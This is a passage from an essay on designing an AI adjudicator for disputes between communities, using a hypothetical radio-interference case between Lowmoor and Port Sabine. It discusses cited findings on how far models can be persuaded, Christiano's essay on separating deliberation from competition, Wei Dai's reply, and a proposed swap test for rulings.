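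A more capable model also isn't necessarily harder to persuade. Hwang and colleagues found that larger models weren't much more resistant to persuasive wording than smaller ones, and that comparing two solutions side by side didn't remove the effect. The models they tested are old, but the results are a reason to test a new adjudicator before assuming it is immune.

In factual disputes, the communities could therefore serve mainly as witnesses and critics who report what they know, suggest where to look, and challenge the adjudicator's draft findings. They would have less need to argue about how to weigh the evidence. This would reduce the advantage of a persuasive advocate while keeping the information each community has, though a poor community would still need help to check a technical report.

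Removing the advocates helps much less in interpretive disputes, because somebody still has to frame the question. The adjudicator could ask whether a community that has declined outside signals must put up with them, or whether a port must turn down a radio that its ships depend on because a neighbour hears three minutes of speech a night. Both are fair descriptions of the dispute, but they point towards different answers. Without advocates, the adjudicator's own framing would determine the outcome, and nobody would have the job of proposing another.

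An adjudicator that chooses the same framing every time might appear very reliable. When Suttle and Lillis had models decide hard cases without arguments, the models gave their usual answer between 71% and 97% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent. This shows that some models have stable preferences in such cases, but not that communities with different values should have to live by them. Advocates at least give Lowmoor a way to tell the adjudicator that it has misunderstood what is at stake.

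### Persuasion and questions of value

Paul Christiano's essay *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition* (2021) discusses a broader version of this problem. He uses "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want, learning from one another and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, fighting wars and running political campaigns. He wants the results of deliberation not to depend on who is winning the competition. AI systems that faithfully serve their users might help by competing on people's behalf, which would leave people time and safety to think.

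Christiano writes that persuasion is the difficult case because it can belong to either activity. People discover good arguments and reconcile conflicting wishes by talking to others, but the same conversation lets each side filter what it says, mislead the other and exploit its fears. Lowmoor may learn something from the lighthouse comparison, even though Port Sabine's advocate chose it to win. Christiano offers no clear way to separate the two, but suggests that groups might deliberate apart for a long time, or agree early on not to manipulate one another.

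He also points out that two parties might gladly agree to treat each other with respect while neither knows which will become more powerful. Once they know, the stronger has less reason to agree. The communities could therefore decide what "interfere" means, or at least who gets the benefit of the doubt, before anyone knows which of them will own the relays. Later advocates would then have less to argue about, although the original negotiations could also be unequal.

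In a reply, Wei Dai questioned whether people can deliberate well without competition. Good habits of reasoning may have spread partly because the groups that had them outcompeted others, and those habits might decay without that pressure. Dai thought that failures of deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed roughly that 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people today could avoid and another 10% to harder ones. He agreed that competition is a useful check on bad thinking and found the prospect of losing it frightening. These are intuitions about the distant future, but the disagreement matters for the adjudicator because protecting Lowmoor from every outside argument would also protect any mistakes it has made.

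Another reader worried that persuasion could become so powerful that people would stop listening to outsiders. Small groups of people who trusted one another could still deliberate, but they couldn't share what they learned with other groups, because nobody could tell an honest argument from manipulation. An order made up of separate communities would be especially vulnerable to this. If Lowmoor saw every argument from Port Sabine as an attack, a hearing before a neutral adjudicator might be one of the few places where the two could still exchange reasons.

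The adjudicator could use a swap test to decide how much authority to give an interpretive ruling. If the same reading wins whichever advocate defends it, the ruling could guide later cases. If the result depends on the advocate, it could settle only the present dispute, leaving the communities to decide what the rule should mean in future. Port Sabine would then have less to gain from one brilliant argument before the adjudicator than it does now, and more to gain from persuading the other communities. No adjudicator would correct for who argued best in those discussions.
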